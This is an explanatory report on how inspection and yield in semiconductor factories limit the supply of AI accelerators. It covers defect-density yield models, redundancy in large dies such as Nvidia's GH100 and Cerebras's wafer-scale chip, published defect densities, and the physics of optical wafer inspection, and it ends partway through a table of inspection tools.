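# How semiconductor process-control inspection limits the supply of advanced AI accelerators

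## What inspection does in making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. Chip factories make its parts on thin disks of silicon called wafers, in hundreds of steps, and almost any step can leave a flaw that ruins a chip. Process control is the inspection and measurement that factories do to keep those steps within tolerance. Inspection is the part that searches for flaws. It helps engineers find problems early, and the number of working accelerators a factory gets from its wafers depends a good deal on how early they find them.

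An AI accelerator is an assembly of parts that a buyer thinks of as one chip. At its centre are one or more compute dies, which do the arithmetic (a die is a single rectangle of silicon cut from a wafer). Next to them are stacks of memory dies joined by vertical connections, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which keep the model's data close to the processor. The compute dies and memory stacks rest on an interposer, a thin wiring layer that connects them. The interposer rests on a substrate, a small stiff board that carries power and signals to and from the rest of the machine. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, produces most of the compute dies and does much of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. If one part is faulty, the manufacturer may have to scrap all the others with it, because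 the bad part often can't be removed after assembly.

### From bare wafer to package

Advanced chips are made on wafers 300 millimetres across and about as thick as a credit card. KLA, the largest maker of inspection tools, outlines how they are processed in its *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), which comes with its annual report. The factory builds each chip up in layers, and most layers go through a similar cycle. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern from a mask (also called a reticle) onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest layers. Etching removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. Polishing flattens the surface so that the next pattern will print in focus, and the cycle starts again, with cleaning and heat treatment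 in between. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper ones form the wiring that connects them.

The process takes more than 700 steps over three months, according to Castellano in *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*. The factory tests every die on the wafer only after the last layer is finished. It then cuts up the wafer and sends the dies that pass to packaging, where each package is tested again. A die that has passed its tests before assembly is called a "known good die", and the economics of a package with ten expensive parts depend heavily on how reliable that label is.

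### Yield and the defects that lower it

Yield is the share of dies, memory stacks or packages that work. A killer defect is one that stops a die from working, such as a particle that bridges two wires or a gap that breaks one. Many defects are not killers, since the same particle may do no harm on an empty patch of silicon. Defect density, usually written D0, is the average number of killer defects per square centimetre of wafer. A larger die is more likely to contain one. Shrinking the features turns more defects into killers, because a particle too small to matter on an older chip can span the gap between two wires on a newer one.

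Engineers separate random defects from systematic ones. Random defects, such as stray particles, can land anywhere. Systematic defects come from a bad interaction between the design and the process, so they recur in the same spot on die after die. A typical example would be a narrow gap that closes whenever the scanner's focus drifts slightly. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* adds variation between wafers and between lots (batches of commonly 25 wafers that travel through the factory together) as another source of loss.

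On older processes, random defects were the only yield problem left by the time volume production began, according to Andrzej Strojwas, chief technologist of the yield-software company PDF Solutions, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*. On the most advanced processes, systematic defects are now the main concern. These depend partly on the chip's design, so a new accelerator can bring new defects to a production line that has been running well for a year. A method of finding defects that works on one design may fail even on a derivative of it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *New Insights Into IC Process Defectivity*.

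Yield also falls during excursions, when a faulty tool, material or process step suddenly raises defects above the factory's normal level. Castellano puts the price of a 3-nanometre TSMC wafer at about $21,760, so an excursion that ruins one 25-wafer lot destroys roughly $544,000 of product.

### Inspection, review, metrology and test

Factories look for trouble in four main ways, and people outside the industry often call all of them "testing".

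| Check | What it detects | When and on what |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Spots where a wafer, mask or package does not look as it should: particles, scratches, broken or bridged lines | Soon after a step, on a sample of wafers |
| Defect review | The type of an individual defect, from a close-up image | Shortly after inspection, on a sample of the spots it flagged |
| Metrology | Dimensions and positions: line width, film thickness, the alignment of one layer with the layer below | Soon after a step, at chosen points on a sample of wafers |
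| Electrical test | Whether the circuits work | Mainly after the last layer, on every die, and again after packaging |

Chipmakers need both inspection, which finds defects such as particles, and metrology, which measures dimensions such as line width, because a wafer can pass one and fail the other. Neither replaces electrical test. Inspection misses some defects, and some of the physical differences it finds are harmless. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *2025-Product Design Enhancement With Test Structures For Non-Contact Detection Of Yield Detractors*, many defects now form below the surface through the interaction of several layers, where optical scans have difficulty detecting them. Electrical test can catch a buried break in a wire, but engineers still have to find where in the die the break is. Electrical test also misses some defects. Price, Rathert and Sutherland (2018),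 writing about chips for cars, describe dies that pass and then fail in use because of a latent defect, meaning a weakness that has not yet broken the circuit.

Few companies make inspection and metrology tools. KLA, of Milpitas, California, is best known for optical wafer inspection. Applied Materials is strong in electron-beam inspection and review, and Hitachi High-Tech in electron microscopes that measure line widths. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography scanners, also sells electron-beam inspection and alignment metrology tools. Onto Innovation and Camtek do much of their business in packaging, and Nova in measuring films and dimensions. Japan's Lasertec launched the first tool for inspecting patterned EUV masks with EUV light in 2019 (Lasertec, 2025), and Fortune (2024) described it as having a near-monopoly in EUV inspection. Three estimates of market share differ, but all put KLA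 far ahead of its nearest rival. Smiley (2026), in *KLA Corportaiton (KLAC)*, an April 2026 analysis for a University of Iowa investment fund, gives KLA about 60% of process control and Applied Materials less than 8%. Castellano gives them 73.8% and 9.8% for 2025, and the market-research firm Global Market Insights gives KLA just over 49%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each source counts. Castellano values the market at $12.9 billion, whereas Yole Group's *+15% in 2025* puts it at more than $18 billion. Castellano's figures imply KLA sales of about $9.5 billion, which would be about 53% of Yole's larger market.

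Yole's total was about 14% of all spending on wafer equipment in 2025, a ratio the industry calls process control intensity. Smiley gives the ratio as 7.4%, but that appears to be KLA's share of equipment spending, which Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Bank of America 2026 Global Technology Conference summary* (2026) puts at 7.5%.

### The learning loop

*Modeling Study of Laser Beam Scattering by Defects on Semiconductor Wafers* (Sandeep and Kokhanovsky, 2017) describes inspection as feedback on the step before it. Engineers use the number, size, shape and material of the defects to adjust that step. In *A fundamental truth of process control*, Price and Sutherland, who both worked for KLA, sum up the case for inspection tools as "You can't fix what you can't find", though this leaves out the work of fixing, which is most of the labour.

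Suppose one chamber of a deposition tool starts to shed flakes of film. Soon after the deposition step, an inspection tool scans a wafer, compares each die with its neighbours and records the coordinates of every spot that differs. It finds three times as many spots as usual. That is enough to raise an alarm but not to act on, because the spots include harmless variations in the film as well as flakes. A review tool, usually an electron microscope, then takes close-up pictures of perhaps a hundred of the spots. Engineers or their software sort the pictures by type and find that most show flakes of the same material.

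Finding the cause is often the slow part. The engineers look at where the flakes lie on the wafer and search the factory's records for what the affected wafers have in common. If every bad wafer went through chamber B and the wafers from chamber A are clean, this may take an afternoon. A defect that arises from two steps several weeks apart can take far longer. Once the engineers have traced the flakes to chamber B, they take it out of service and clean or repair it. Then they run a few wafers through it and inspect them at the same point as before. If the count is back to normal, the chamber returns to production, but the factory won't know whether yield has also recovered until electrical test.

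Engineers repeat the same loop many times on a new manufacturing process, mostly to address systematic defects, and the fix is more often a change to the recipe or the design than a repair. Repeating the loop raises yield from its low starting level, and yield rises faster when each round is shorter.

Factories inspect wafers during production because the electrical test that checks every die comes too late to catch a problem early. If a flaw arises in week two of a thirteen-week process and nobody notices until the end, another eleven weeks of wafers will have gone through the same faulty step. For a factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month, that is about 25,000 wafers, worth some $540 million at Castellano's price. Many of their dies might still work, and real factories shorten the wait by taking electrical measurements on special test structures partway through. Still, the number of wafers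 at risk explains why Sandeep and Kokhanovsky insist on finding defects as soon as they occur. Early inspection also helps engineers learn faster. A team that had to wait three months to find out whether a fix had worked could try only four fixes a year, one after another, while inspection right after the step can give a first answer within days.

### Why a factory can run with less of it

Factories don't have nearly enough tools or time to inspect every wafer after every step, so they follow a sampling plan that specifies which wafers to inspect, after which steps and over how much of their area. *Critical Dimension Sample Planning for 300 mm Wafer Fabs* (Lee, Nurani and colleagues, 2001) covers the equivalent problem for measuring line widths. Its plan sets how many lots to measure, how many wafers in each lot and how many places on each wafer. A good plan limits the number of lots processed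 before anyone notices an excursion.

If a factory inspects one lot in ten after a given layer, an excursion that begins at a random moment will run through four or five lots, on average, before one is inspected. At one lot in twenty, it will run through nine or ten. Both figures assume that the tool catches the excursion at the first opportunity. If it does so only half the time, the one-in-ten plan lets through another ten lots on average. The excursions a tool misses are likely to be small, and in the experience of Price and Sutherland, small excursions usually cost a factory more in lost product than dramatic ones. KLA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound, because a mild excursion can go on for weeks while a catastrophic one gets noticed and stopped.

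A factory that is short of inspection tools can keep its wafers moving by inspecting fewer lots or dropping some inspection points. It can't skip lithography in the same way, because a wafer has to go through a scanner for every layer that needs a pattern. In DQ India's *Who really controls chip supply?*, Elena Barbarini of Yole Group calls ASML's EUV scanners a structural bottleneck on which the whole roadmap for advanced chips depends. She names KLA as the leader in inspection but says nothing comparable about its tools.

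A factory can cut inspection only so far. A flaw on a mask repeats in every field the scanner prints, so running an advanced layer with an uninspected mask would be reckless. A factory bringing up a new process needs inspection most, because that is when it knows least about what is wrong. Switching to another supplier is also slow, since Barbarini puts the time to qualify an alternative tool at 6 to 18 months. KLA staff writing in Semiconductor Digest report that several factories added inspection steps and got wafers through faster. If that holds generally, cutting inspection could reduce a factory's throughput somewhat, as well as its yield.

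The number of working dies is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the yield. A shortage of scanners limits the number of wafers, while a shortage of inspection tools mostly lowers yield and slows its improvement. The loss can be large. If yield is 60% instead of 70%, the same wafers give one-seventh fewer working dies. A factory with spare capacity could make up the difference by processing one-sixth more wafers. In that case, inspection is not what economists call a binding constraint, an input so scarce that adding more of any other input does not increase output.

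Evidence that yield limits the supply of accelerators does not by itself show that a shortage of inspection tools limits it. Yield can be low because a process is new or a die is very large, even in a factory with all the inspection tools it needs. Showing that a tool shortage limits supply also requires evidence that chipmakers inspect less than they would choose to because they cannot get the tools, and that their yield is lower as a result.

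## A compute die as large as the exposure field

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022, has one compute die, the GH100, with an area that Nvidia gives as 814 square millimetres. TSMC makes it on a process called 4N, a variant of its 5-nanometre generation. A lithography scanner prints a wafer one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle it can print, called the exposure field or reticle limit, measures about 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the GH100 fills 95% of it. *Wafer-scale Computing* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) identifies two limits on the computing power of an ordinary chip, the exposure field and how densely a factory can pack transistors.

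### The Poisson model

In the simplest yield model, each killer defect lands on the wafer independently of the others. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so at a defect density (D0) of 0.1 per square centimetre it has about 71 killer defects. Each one has a 1.15% chance of landing on a particular GH100 die and a 98.85% chance of missing it. The die works only if all 71 miss, which has a probability of 0.9885 to the power of 71, or about 44%.

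Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, derives the general formula in the same way. A wafer of area W has D0 × W defects, and a die of area A escapes all of them with probability

Y = (1 − A/W)^(D0 × W)

When the wafer is much larger than the die, this is very close to

Y = exp(−A × D0)

which is the Poisson model. The product A × D0 is the average number of killer defects per die. For the GH100 at D0 = 0.1 it is 0.814, and the yield is 44%. For a die of 100 square millimetres it is 0.1, and the yield is 90%.

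The number of working chips per wafer is the yield times the number of dies on the wafer. Dividing the wafer's area by the GH100's gives 87 dies, but some at the rim would be incomplete. A common approximation for the number of whole dies, where d is the wafer's diameter, is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), which gives 63. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips, gives 72 for a die of the same area. Using 72 instead of 63 wouldn't affect the comparisons below.

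At D0 = 0.2, the large die's yield is 20%, so about 12 of the 63 dies on a wafer work. At D0 = 0.1, about 28 do. Halving the defect density therefore more than doubles the number of good dies per wafer. For 100-square-millimetre dies, of which a wafer holds about 640, the same improvement raises the number of good dies from about 524 to 579, or roughly 10%.

Even lowering D0 by 0.01 gives about 8.5% more good GH100s but only 1% more of the small dies, so a maker of large dies has more reason to pay for inspection. KLA's managers made a similar argument to investors in May 2026, according to Quartr's *J.P. Morgan 54th Annual Global Technology, Media and Communications Conference summary* (2026).

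The Poisson model also helps engineers decide which defects to tackle first. The total D0 is the sum of the contributions from each process step, so they can calculate how much fixing one step would raise the yield. If one etching step accounts for 0.02 of a total D0 of 0.1, eliminating its defects would raise the GH100's yield from 44% to 52%.

### When defects cluster

Defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a burst of flakes can put many defects in one region of a wafer and leave the rest clean. UMBC's *Economics*, a set of university lecture notes, illustrates this with a wafer of 22 chips. The wafer yields 12 good chips when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are clustered, because clustered defects often land on the same chip. The Poisson model doesn't account for clustering, so it tends to underestimate the yield of large dies.

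In 1964 B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with the problem by letting the defect density itself vary. Suppose half of all wafers had no killer defects and the other half had 0.2 per square centimetre. The average would still be 0.1, but the GH100's yield would be the average of 100% and 20%, which is about 60%. Clean wafers gain more than dirty ones lose. Murphy's model applies the same averaging to a smoother spread of densities, a triangular distribution that runs from zero to twice D0 and peaks at D0. The result is

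Y = [(1 − exp(−A × D0)) / (A × D0)]²

or about 47% for the GH100 at D0 = 0.1.

The negative binomial model uses a gamma distribution in place of the triangle. Its shape depends on a cluster parameter, a, which engineers can fit to their own data:

Y = (1 + A × D0/a)^(−a)

A small a means that defects are heavily clustered. As a grows, the formula approaches the Poisson model. With a = 3, the GH100's yield is about 49%. With a = 1, the formula becomes the Seeds model, in which most regions have fairly few defects and a few regions have very many. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made from several dies, describes the Seeds and negative binomial models as the most widely used.

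| Model | What it assumes about defect density | 814 mm² die, D0 = 0.2 | 814 mm² die, D0 = 0.1 | 100 mm² die, D0 = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | The same everywhere, no clustering | 20% | 44% | 90% |
| Murphy | Varies between zero and twice the average | 24% | 47% | 91% |
| Negative binomial, a = 3 | Varies, with moderate clustering | 27% | 49% | 91% |
| Seeds | Varies widely, with strong clustering | 38% | 55% | 91% |

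The choice of yield model hardly matters for the small die, but it changes both the large die's predicted yield and the predicted gain from reducing defects. Halving the defect density, D0, adds about 16 good large dies per wafer under the Poisson model but only 11 under the Seeds model.

Engineers can estimate *a* by counting the defects on each die. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, divides the square of the mean count by the difference between the variance and the mean, and puts typical values between about 0.3 and 7. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) give 1.5 to 2 for typical memory chips and microprocessors. These values may not apply to a GH100. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* notes that the usual formula assumes clusters are larger than the chip, and that a chip of about a square inch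 (645 square millimetres) may well be larger than the clusters. The yield of a die that spans several independent clusters is closer to the Poisson prediction, so a value of *a* measured on small chips would overstate it.

All four formulas also leave out systematic losses, which Leachman handles with a separate multiplier. In a survey of chip factories in 2002 and 2003, he and a colleague found a 250-nanometre device with a 70% systematic yield and an 82% random yield, which multiply to 57%. Systematic losses exceeded random losses in eight of the eleven devices they analysed. If one GH100 in ten failed for systematic reasons, the Poisson yield at D0 = 0.1 would drop from 44% to 40%.

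### Spare units and partly disabled chips

The main objection to the 44% figure is that Nvidia doesn't have to scrap every die with a killer defect. Much of the GH100 consists of identical arithmetic units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The full die has 144, but the main version of the H100, the SXM5, has only 132 enabled. The PCIe version, a card for standard server slots, has 114. The SXM5 also uses only 10 of the die's 12 memory controllers, 50 of its 60 megabytes of cache and five of six possible HBM stacks. If a defect disables one SM, Nvidia can switch that SM off and still sell the chip at full specification.

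Reworking the example requires a guess at how much of the die the SMs occupy. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring take up perhaps as much as half of a large chip, so this calculation assigns the other half to the SMs. The first case assumes that any defect outside the SMs is fatal. At D0 = 0.1, each half has 0.407 killer defects on average, and the half without SMs has none 67% of the time. The SMs come in pairs, and Nvidia can switch off six pairs, so the die can survive six defects in the SMs. The chance of seven or more random defects there is less than one in a million, so the yield is 67%.

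Now suppose that the memory controllers and cache take up 30% of the die, in six equal sections, and that Nvidia can do without any one section. Only the remaining 20% of the die has to be perfect, and the yield rises to 83%.

| What Nvidia can switch off | Yield at D0 = 0.2 | Yield at D0 = 0.1 | Good dies per wafer, from 0.2 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 44% | 12 to 28 |
| Up to 12 SMs | 44% | 67% | 28 to 42 |
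| Up to 12 SMs and one memory section | 67% | 83% | 42 to 52 |

The area shares are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Redundancy can raise yield as much as halving the defect density, D0. It also reduces the gain from cleaner production. Halving D0 adds 16 good dies per wafer without spares but only 10 with both kinds. Applying the plain Poisson formula to the whole die will underestimate accelerator output and exaggerate the effect of a change in D0.

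Twelve spare SMs are far more than random defects at these densities would require. Nvidia probably wants the rest to cover SMs that work but run too slowly or draw too much power, clustered defects, and the higher defect densities of early production.

Redundancy can't save every die. Some circuits exist only once, such as those that connect the chip to its host computer, and a short circuit in the power wiring can disable the whole die wherever it occurs. A dense cluster of defects can use up the spares. The SMs are copies of one layout, so a systematic defect may affect all of them, including the spares. The position of the damage also matters, because Nvidia arranges the SMs in eight large groups and the SXM5 needs all eight. A die that has lost a whole group can at best go into a PCIe card, which can use seven.

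A salvaged die may also provide less computing power than a full accelerator. The PCIe version of the H100 has 14% fewer SMs than the SXM5 version and, according to Nvidia, delivers 65% of its performance across ten applications. Much of that gap probably comes from running at half the power, but counting every saleable die as a full H100 would still overstate the computing power of a wafer.

### A chip the size of a wafer

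Cerebras has taken redundancy much further. Its Wafer Scale Engine 3 is a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres, so each wafer yields one chip at most. Because the chip is larger than the exposure field, the company uses field stitching to join the areas printed by neighbouring shots into one circuit. At D0 = 0.1, such a chip would have 46 killer defects on average, and the Poisson model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^20 that it would have none.

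Cerebras limits the area lost to each defect by making the cores very small. The chip has 970,000 cores of about 0.05 square millimetres each, of which 900,000 are active. When a core is faulty, the chip's wiring routes around it to a nearby spare. Cerebras calculates that 46 defects would disable about 2 square millimetres of cores. A wafer of GPUs the size of the GH100 would have 59 defects, which would disable about 360 square millimetres because each would disable a core of about 6 square millimetres.

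The comparison is correct, but it overstates the practical difference. Cerebras leaves 93% of its cores active and Nvidia leaves 92% of the SMs active in the SXM5, so the two companies give up about the same share of their units. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* describes the first version of the chip as having only 1% to 1.5% spare cores, which stayed disabled even where there was nothing to repair. With small cores, a designer can make a chip of any size almost immune to scattered random defects. Clustered defects are harder to handle, and Cerebras accepts that a cluster could still disable the whole chip.

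Tesla instead built Dojo, its AI training computer, from tiles that each join 25 separate dies of 645 square millimetres. At D0 = 0.1 and without redundancy, each die would have a 52% chance of working, but a manufacturer can test separate dies and discard the bad ones before assembly. This approach works better with smaller dies, particularly on a new process where defects are common. Assembly causes its own yield losses, which "Packaging Nvidia's Blackwell on CoWoS" covers.

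### Published defect densities

The value of 0.1 in these examples is close to TSMC's published figures for older processes. In 2019 TSMC disclosed 0.09 defects per square centimetre for its 7-nanometre process, three quarters after volume production began. In August 2020 it showed a chart with the 5-nanometre process at about 0.10 to 0.11 (Cutress, 2020, *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*).

For its 3- and 2-nanometre processes, TSMC has disclosed comparisons rather than numbers, which aren't enough to calculate the yield of an 814-square-millimetre die. In April 2025 it reported that N2, its 2-nanometre process, had a lower defect density two quarters before mass production than its 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes had at the same stage (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*). N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC's annual report for that year describes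 "excellent progress" in its yield. In April 2026 TSMC said that N2's yield was improving faster than that of the 3-nanometre process had, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

TSMC reports that the yield of a 256-megabit memory test chip on N2 passed 50% in April 2023 and 80% a year later. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* warns against treating such figures as the yield of a commercial processor. The test chip is a highly repetitive memory array, while an accelerator contains many kinds of circuit and covers a much larger area.

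Some indirect evidence suggests that TSMC can make large dies in quantity. The company expects its shipments of dies over 500 square millimetres to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026, according to *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026). That figure isn't specific to N2, and shipments can grow because a factory starts more wafers as well as because a larger share of its dies work.

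In September 2024 Intel disclosed a defect density below 0.4 per square centimetre for 18A, its process with gate-all-around transistors. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* used that figure to estimate a yield of about 64% for a laptop processor die of 115 square millimetres. At the same density, a die the size of the GH100 would have a Poisson yield of about 4% before accounting for any redundancy, so a process can be ready for laptop chips long before it is ready for the largest accelerators.

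Other figures in circulation are estimates or assumptions by outsiders:

- The research firm BlueFin estimated in 2026 that 18A had reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range typical of mature processes, as reported in TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly*.
- A figure of 0.5 for Intel's next process, 14A, in June 2026 appears in Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch*, a weaker source.
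- *CATCH* (2025), an academic cost model, uses 0.5 for 3 nanometres as an input. At that density fewer than 2% of GH100-sized dies would be free of killer defects, so anyone who borrows the number for an accelerator forecast should treat it with caution.

### The cost of learning more slowly

Defect density falls as engineers find and fix problems, so a chipmaker's output during a ramp (the period when it is building up production) depends on how quickly it falls. A simple curve is enough to show the effect:

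D0(t) = 0.1 + 0.1 × exp(−t/6)

where t is the number of months since production began. Defect density starts at 0.2, reaches 0.137 after six months and is 0.114 at the end of the first year. Suppose the factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with 63 dies the size of the GH100. If every die has to be perfect, it makes about 2.4 million good dies in the year.

Suppose engineers take three months longer to find the first important problems, so defect density stays at 0.2 for those three months and then falls along the same curve. The factory loses about 355,000 good dies in the first year, or 15% of its output. If Nvidia can switch off 12 SMs, the loss is about 334,000 out of 4.2 million, or 8%. If it can also do without one memory section, the loss is about 252,000 out of 5.7 million, or 4%.

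These losses occur because the delay adds three months of production at the starting yield and removes three months at the yield the factory would have reached by the end of the year. Once both yield curves have flattened out, the delayed factory makes as many good dies per month as it would have without the delay, but it doesn't make up the ones it has already lost. In practice the loss would probably be somewhat smaller, because factories start fewer wafers in the early months, when the gap between the two curves is widest.

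Factories differ widely in how quickly they improve yield. In Leachman's survey, yield losses fell by an average of 4% to 6.5% a month on processes from 350 to 180 nanometres. On the 180-nanometre process, they fell by about 2% a month in the slowest case and 12% in the fastest. Those processes are more than twenty years old. In November 2025, Intel said that 18A yields were rising by about 7% a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025). That figure isn't directly comparable with Leachman's because it measures the rise in yield rather than the fall in losses.

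Inspection is one of several things that affect how fast factories learn. TSMC attributes faster learning to high production volume and a wide variety of products, both of which expose more problems. Leachman recommends using inspection tools as intensively as possible. Factories that did this inspected the first products on a new process much more heavily than mature products. When demand fell, they used the spare capacity to inspect more wafers at more points.

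The three-month delay in this example is an assumption; the survey did not measure how much a shortage of inspection tools would slow learning. For short delays, the number of lost dies is roughly proportional to the delay, so a one-month delay would mean about a third as many lost dies.

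## Optical inspection on a 2-nanometre production line

The defects that matter on a 2-nanometre line are many times smaller than the wavelength of the light used to find them. The name "2-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips, not to any dimension on them. Imec, a Belgian research centre, represents that generation with wiring that repeats every 30 nanometres at its tightest, according to an abstract from SPIE, the optics society. Each line and each gap is then about 15 nanometres wide, so a particle of that size can bridge two lines. Some of KLA's optical tools look for such defects with wavelengths of 190 to 260 nanometres, according to Anantha's *EUV Print Check with Broadband Plasma Wafer Inspection*.

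Electron microscopes can resolve the defects on a 2-nanometre production line, but they are far too slow to search whole wafers, so factories search mostly with light.

### Detecting a defect without resolving it

Optical inspection detects places where the wafer returns slightly more or less light than it should, without forming a sharp picture of the defect. A telescope can likewise detect a star without resolving its disc, because the star makes one spot of the image brighter than the sky around it.

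The wafer moves back and forth under a beam of light, and a sensor records the light that comes back. The sensor adds up several exposures of each point as the wafer passes, which collects more light without stopping the scan. A computer then subtracts the image of a small area in one die from the image of the same area in a nearby die. The difference is close to zero where the two dies match, and a defect in either one leaves a bright or dark spot. Comparison with a third die shows which of the two has the defect.

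KLA, which sells the inspection tools, says this method can detect defects as small as one-twentieth of the wavelength, with pixels at least twice the size of the defect. At a wavelength of 200 nanometres, the smallest detectable defect would be about 10 nanometres. This is a best case, because a defect's contrast varies greatly with its shape, its material and the films beneath it.

The next step is to decide how large a difference counts as a suspected defect. A 300-millimetre wafer scanned with 50-nanometre pixels gives about 28 trillion pixels. (The pixel size is an assumption, but Cappel (2015), in a presentation for KLA, gave a similar scale of up to 20 terabytes of data per wafer.) If the noise follows a normal distribution, a threshold of five standard deviations would flag about 16 million pixels on a defect-free wafer, six would flag about 56,000, and seven would flag about 70.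 Raising the threshold also causes the inspection to miss real defects, starting with the smallest.

Much of the noise in optical inspection comes from the wafer itself. Slightly rough line edges and small changes in film thickness differ from die to die and do no harm. In 2008 Kazmiruk and Savitskaja wrote in *Consideration of arrayed e-beam microcolumn based systems potentialities for wafer defects inspection* that harmless defects could make up 90% of those detected. Software therefore filters suspected defects by properties such as brightness, shape and position in the circuit. Reut, of Applied Materials, describes a funnel that starts with trillions of pixels, reduces them to millions of suspected defects and ends with a map of several hundred. He expects the filtering to get harder at 2 nanometres, where the signal from a killer defect looks much like noise, and he proposes using machine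 learning to separate them. When the filter lets too many harmless defects through, the electron microscopes spend their time imaging them.

Engineers also use the chip's design to narrow the search. They can set a lower threshold where lines run close together and a higher one where a particle would do no damage. The design can also replace the neighbouring die as the reference, which matters when every die has the same defect.

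### Bright-field, dark-field and the plasma source

A bright-field tool collects the light that the wafer reflects, so the circuit pattern appears in the image. A dark-field tool collects only the light that the wafer scatters to the side, so a clean, flat surface appears black and a particle appears as a bright point. Dust on a table shows up in much the same way under a torch held close to the surface.

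A finished pattern also scatters light, which would swamp the signal from a small particle. Repeating lines send most of that light out at a few fixed angles, so a dark-field tool can block those angles with a filter and keep the rest. Hitachi High-Tech's DI4600, described in *Dark Field Wafer Defect Inspection System DI4600*, combines such filters with a thin sheet of light. Dark-field tools are good at finding particles quickly, but bright-field tools are generally better at finding faults in the pattern itself, such as a line that is slightly too thin.

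KLA's best-known bright-field tools use a broadband plasma source. A laser heats a small volume of gas into a plasma that glows very brightly over a wide range of wavelengths, and the operator selects the band that suits the layer being inspected. A laser that lit the wafer directly could also be very bright but would offer only one wavelength.

The choice of wavelength matters because light reflects from the top and bottom of each transparent film on the wafer, and the reflections interfere. Depending on the wavelength, this interference can make a defect stand out or hide it. Rough edges also scatter light of a single wavelength into a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots, and using a band of wavelengths reduces this noise by smoothing the pattern. *High speed optical inspection of wafers*, by Juschkin, Virk and Anantha, lists a stronger defect signal and lower wafer noise as advantages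 of broadband light. All three work for KLA, but the physics they describe is standard.

### Why smaller defects are so much harder to find

For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the intensity of scattered light follows Rayleigh's law:

I ∝ d⁶ / λ⁴

where d is the particle's diameter and λ is the wavelength. The light wave drives the electrons in the particle back and forth, and they radiate a small wave of their own. The strength of that wave is proportional to the particle's volume, or d³. Intensity is the square of the wave's strength, which gives d⁶. A particle of half the diameter therefore scatters one sixty-fourth as much light.

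Shorter wavelengths are of limited help. Going from 260 to 190 nanometres increases the scattering by a factor of 3.5, which offsets only a 19% reduction in particle diameter.

Sandeep and Kokhanovsky simulated silicon spheres on a bare silicon wafer, lit by a 193-nanometre laser, and found a gentler decline in scattering. Reducing the radius from 40 to 20 nanometres cut the peak scattered intensity by a factor of 10 or 20, depending on the light's polarisation. The larger spheres were too big for Rayleigh's law to apply exactly, and the signal from the smallest ones was close to the simulation's numerical noise, which would make the decline look shallower. Even with the better polarisation, spheres with a radius below 10 nanometres could not be distinguished from that noise. The simulated wafer was perfectly smooth, and they expect surface roughness to set the detection limit on real wafers.

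Bright-field tools lose signal more slowly as defects shrink. The small wave from the defect interferes with the much stronger wave reflected by the wafer, and the resulting change in brightness is proportional to d³. Halving the diameter therefore reduces the signal by a factor of eight instead of 64. But the defect has to stand out against a bright background with its own noise.

Engineers can recover some of the lost signal by scanning more slowly. Smaller pixels reduce the background mixed in with the defect, but halving their width quadruples their number. A scan with 50-nanometre pixels reads 28 trillion of them in an hour, or about 8 billion per second. With 25-nanometre pixels, the same electronics would need four hours. Spending longer on each pixel also helps, but when the random arrival of photons is the main source of noise, doubling the signal-to-noise ratio takes four times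 as much light.

Chipmakers can't always avoid the delay by using a brighter lamp, because too much ultraviolet light changes some layers, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. KLA's product list, *Defect Inspection and Review*, describes sensors for its Voyager 1035 that convert 30% more of the incoming light into signal, so the tool can inspect photoresist with a lower dose of light.

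### Tools in use and how fast they are

KLA introduced the first automated inspection tool for patterned wafers in 1984, to replace people looking through microscopes. In the 1990s, a hundredfold increase in data rate made the tools fast enough to inspect wafers during production, according to KLA's history of the product line. KLA's current broadband plasma tools for advanced logic are the 2965 and the 3935. The 2965 has a wavelength band for detecting defects in nanosheets, the thin stacked channels of gate-all-around transistors, and customers are evaluating a successor with better nanosheet detection. Many defects in these transistors lie beneath the surface, and "Electron-beam inspection of gate-all-around transistors" covers them.

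Hitachi High-Tech launched the DI4600 in December 2023 with about 20% higher throughput than its predecessor, according to *Hitachi Dark Field Wafer Defect Inspection System DI4600* (2023). The company's LS9600, which inspects unpatterned wafers, is about 2.6 times as fast as its predecessor at the sensitivity leading-edge factories need, according to Magazine Industry USA's *Hitachi High-Tech Launches High-Throughput and High-Sensitivity Wafer Surface Inspection System LS9600*. Factories run these wafers through their process tools to check whether the tools are shedding particles.

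| Tool | Method | Main use | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLA 3935 | Broadband plasma, deep ultraviolet | Finding and monitoring defects at 5 nm and below; checking EUV masks from printed wafers | None in KLA's product list |
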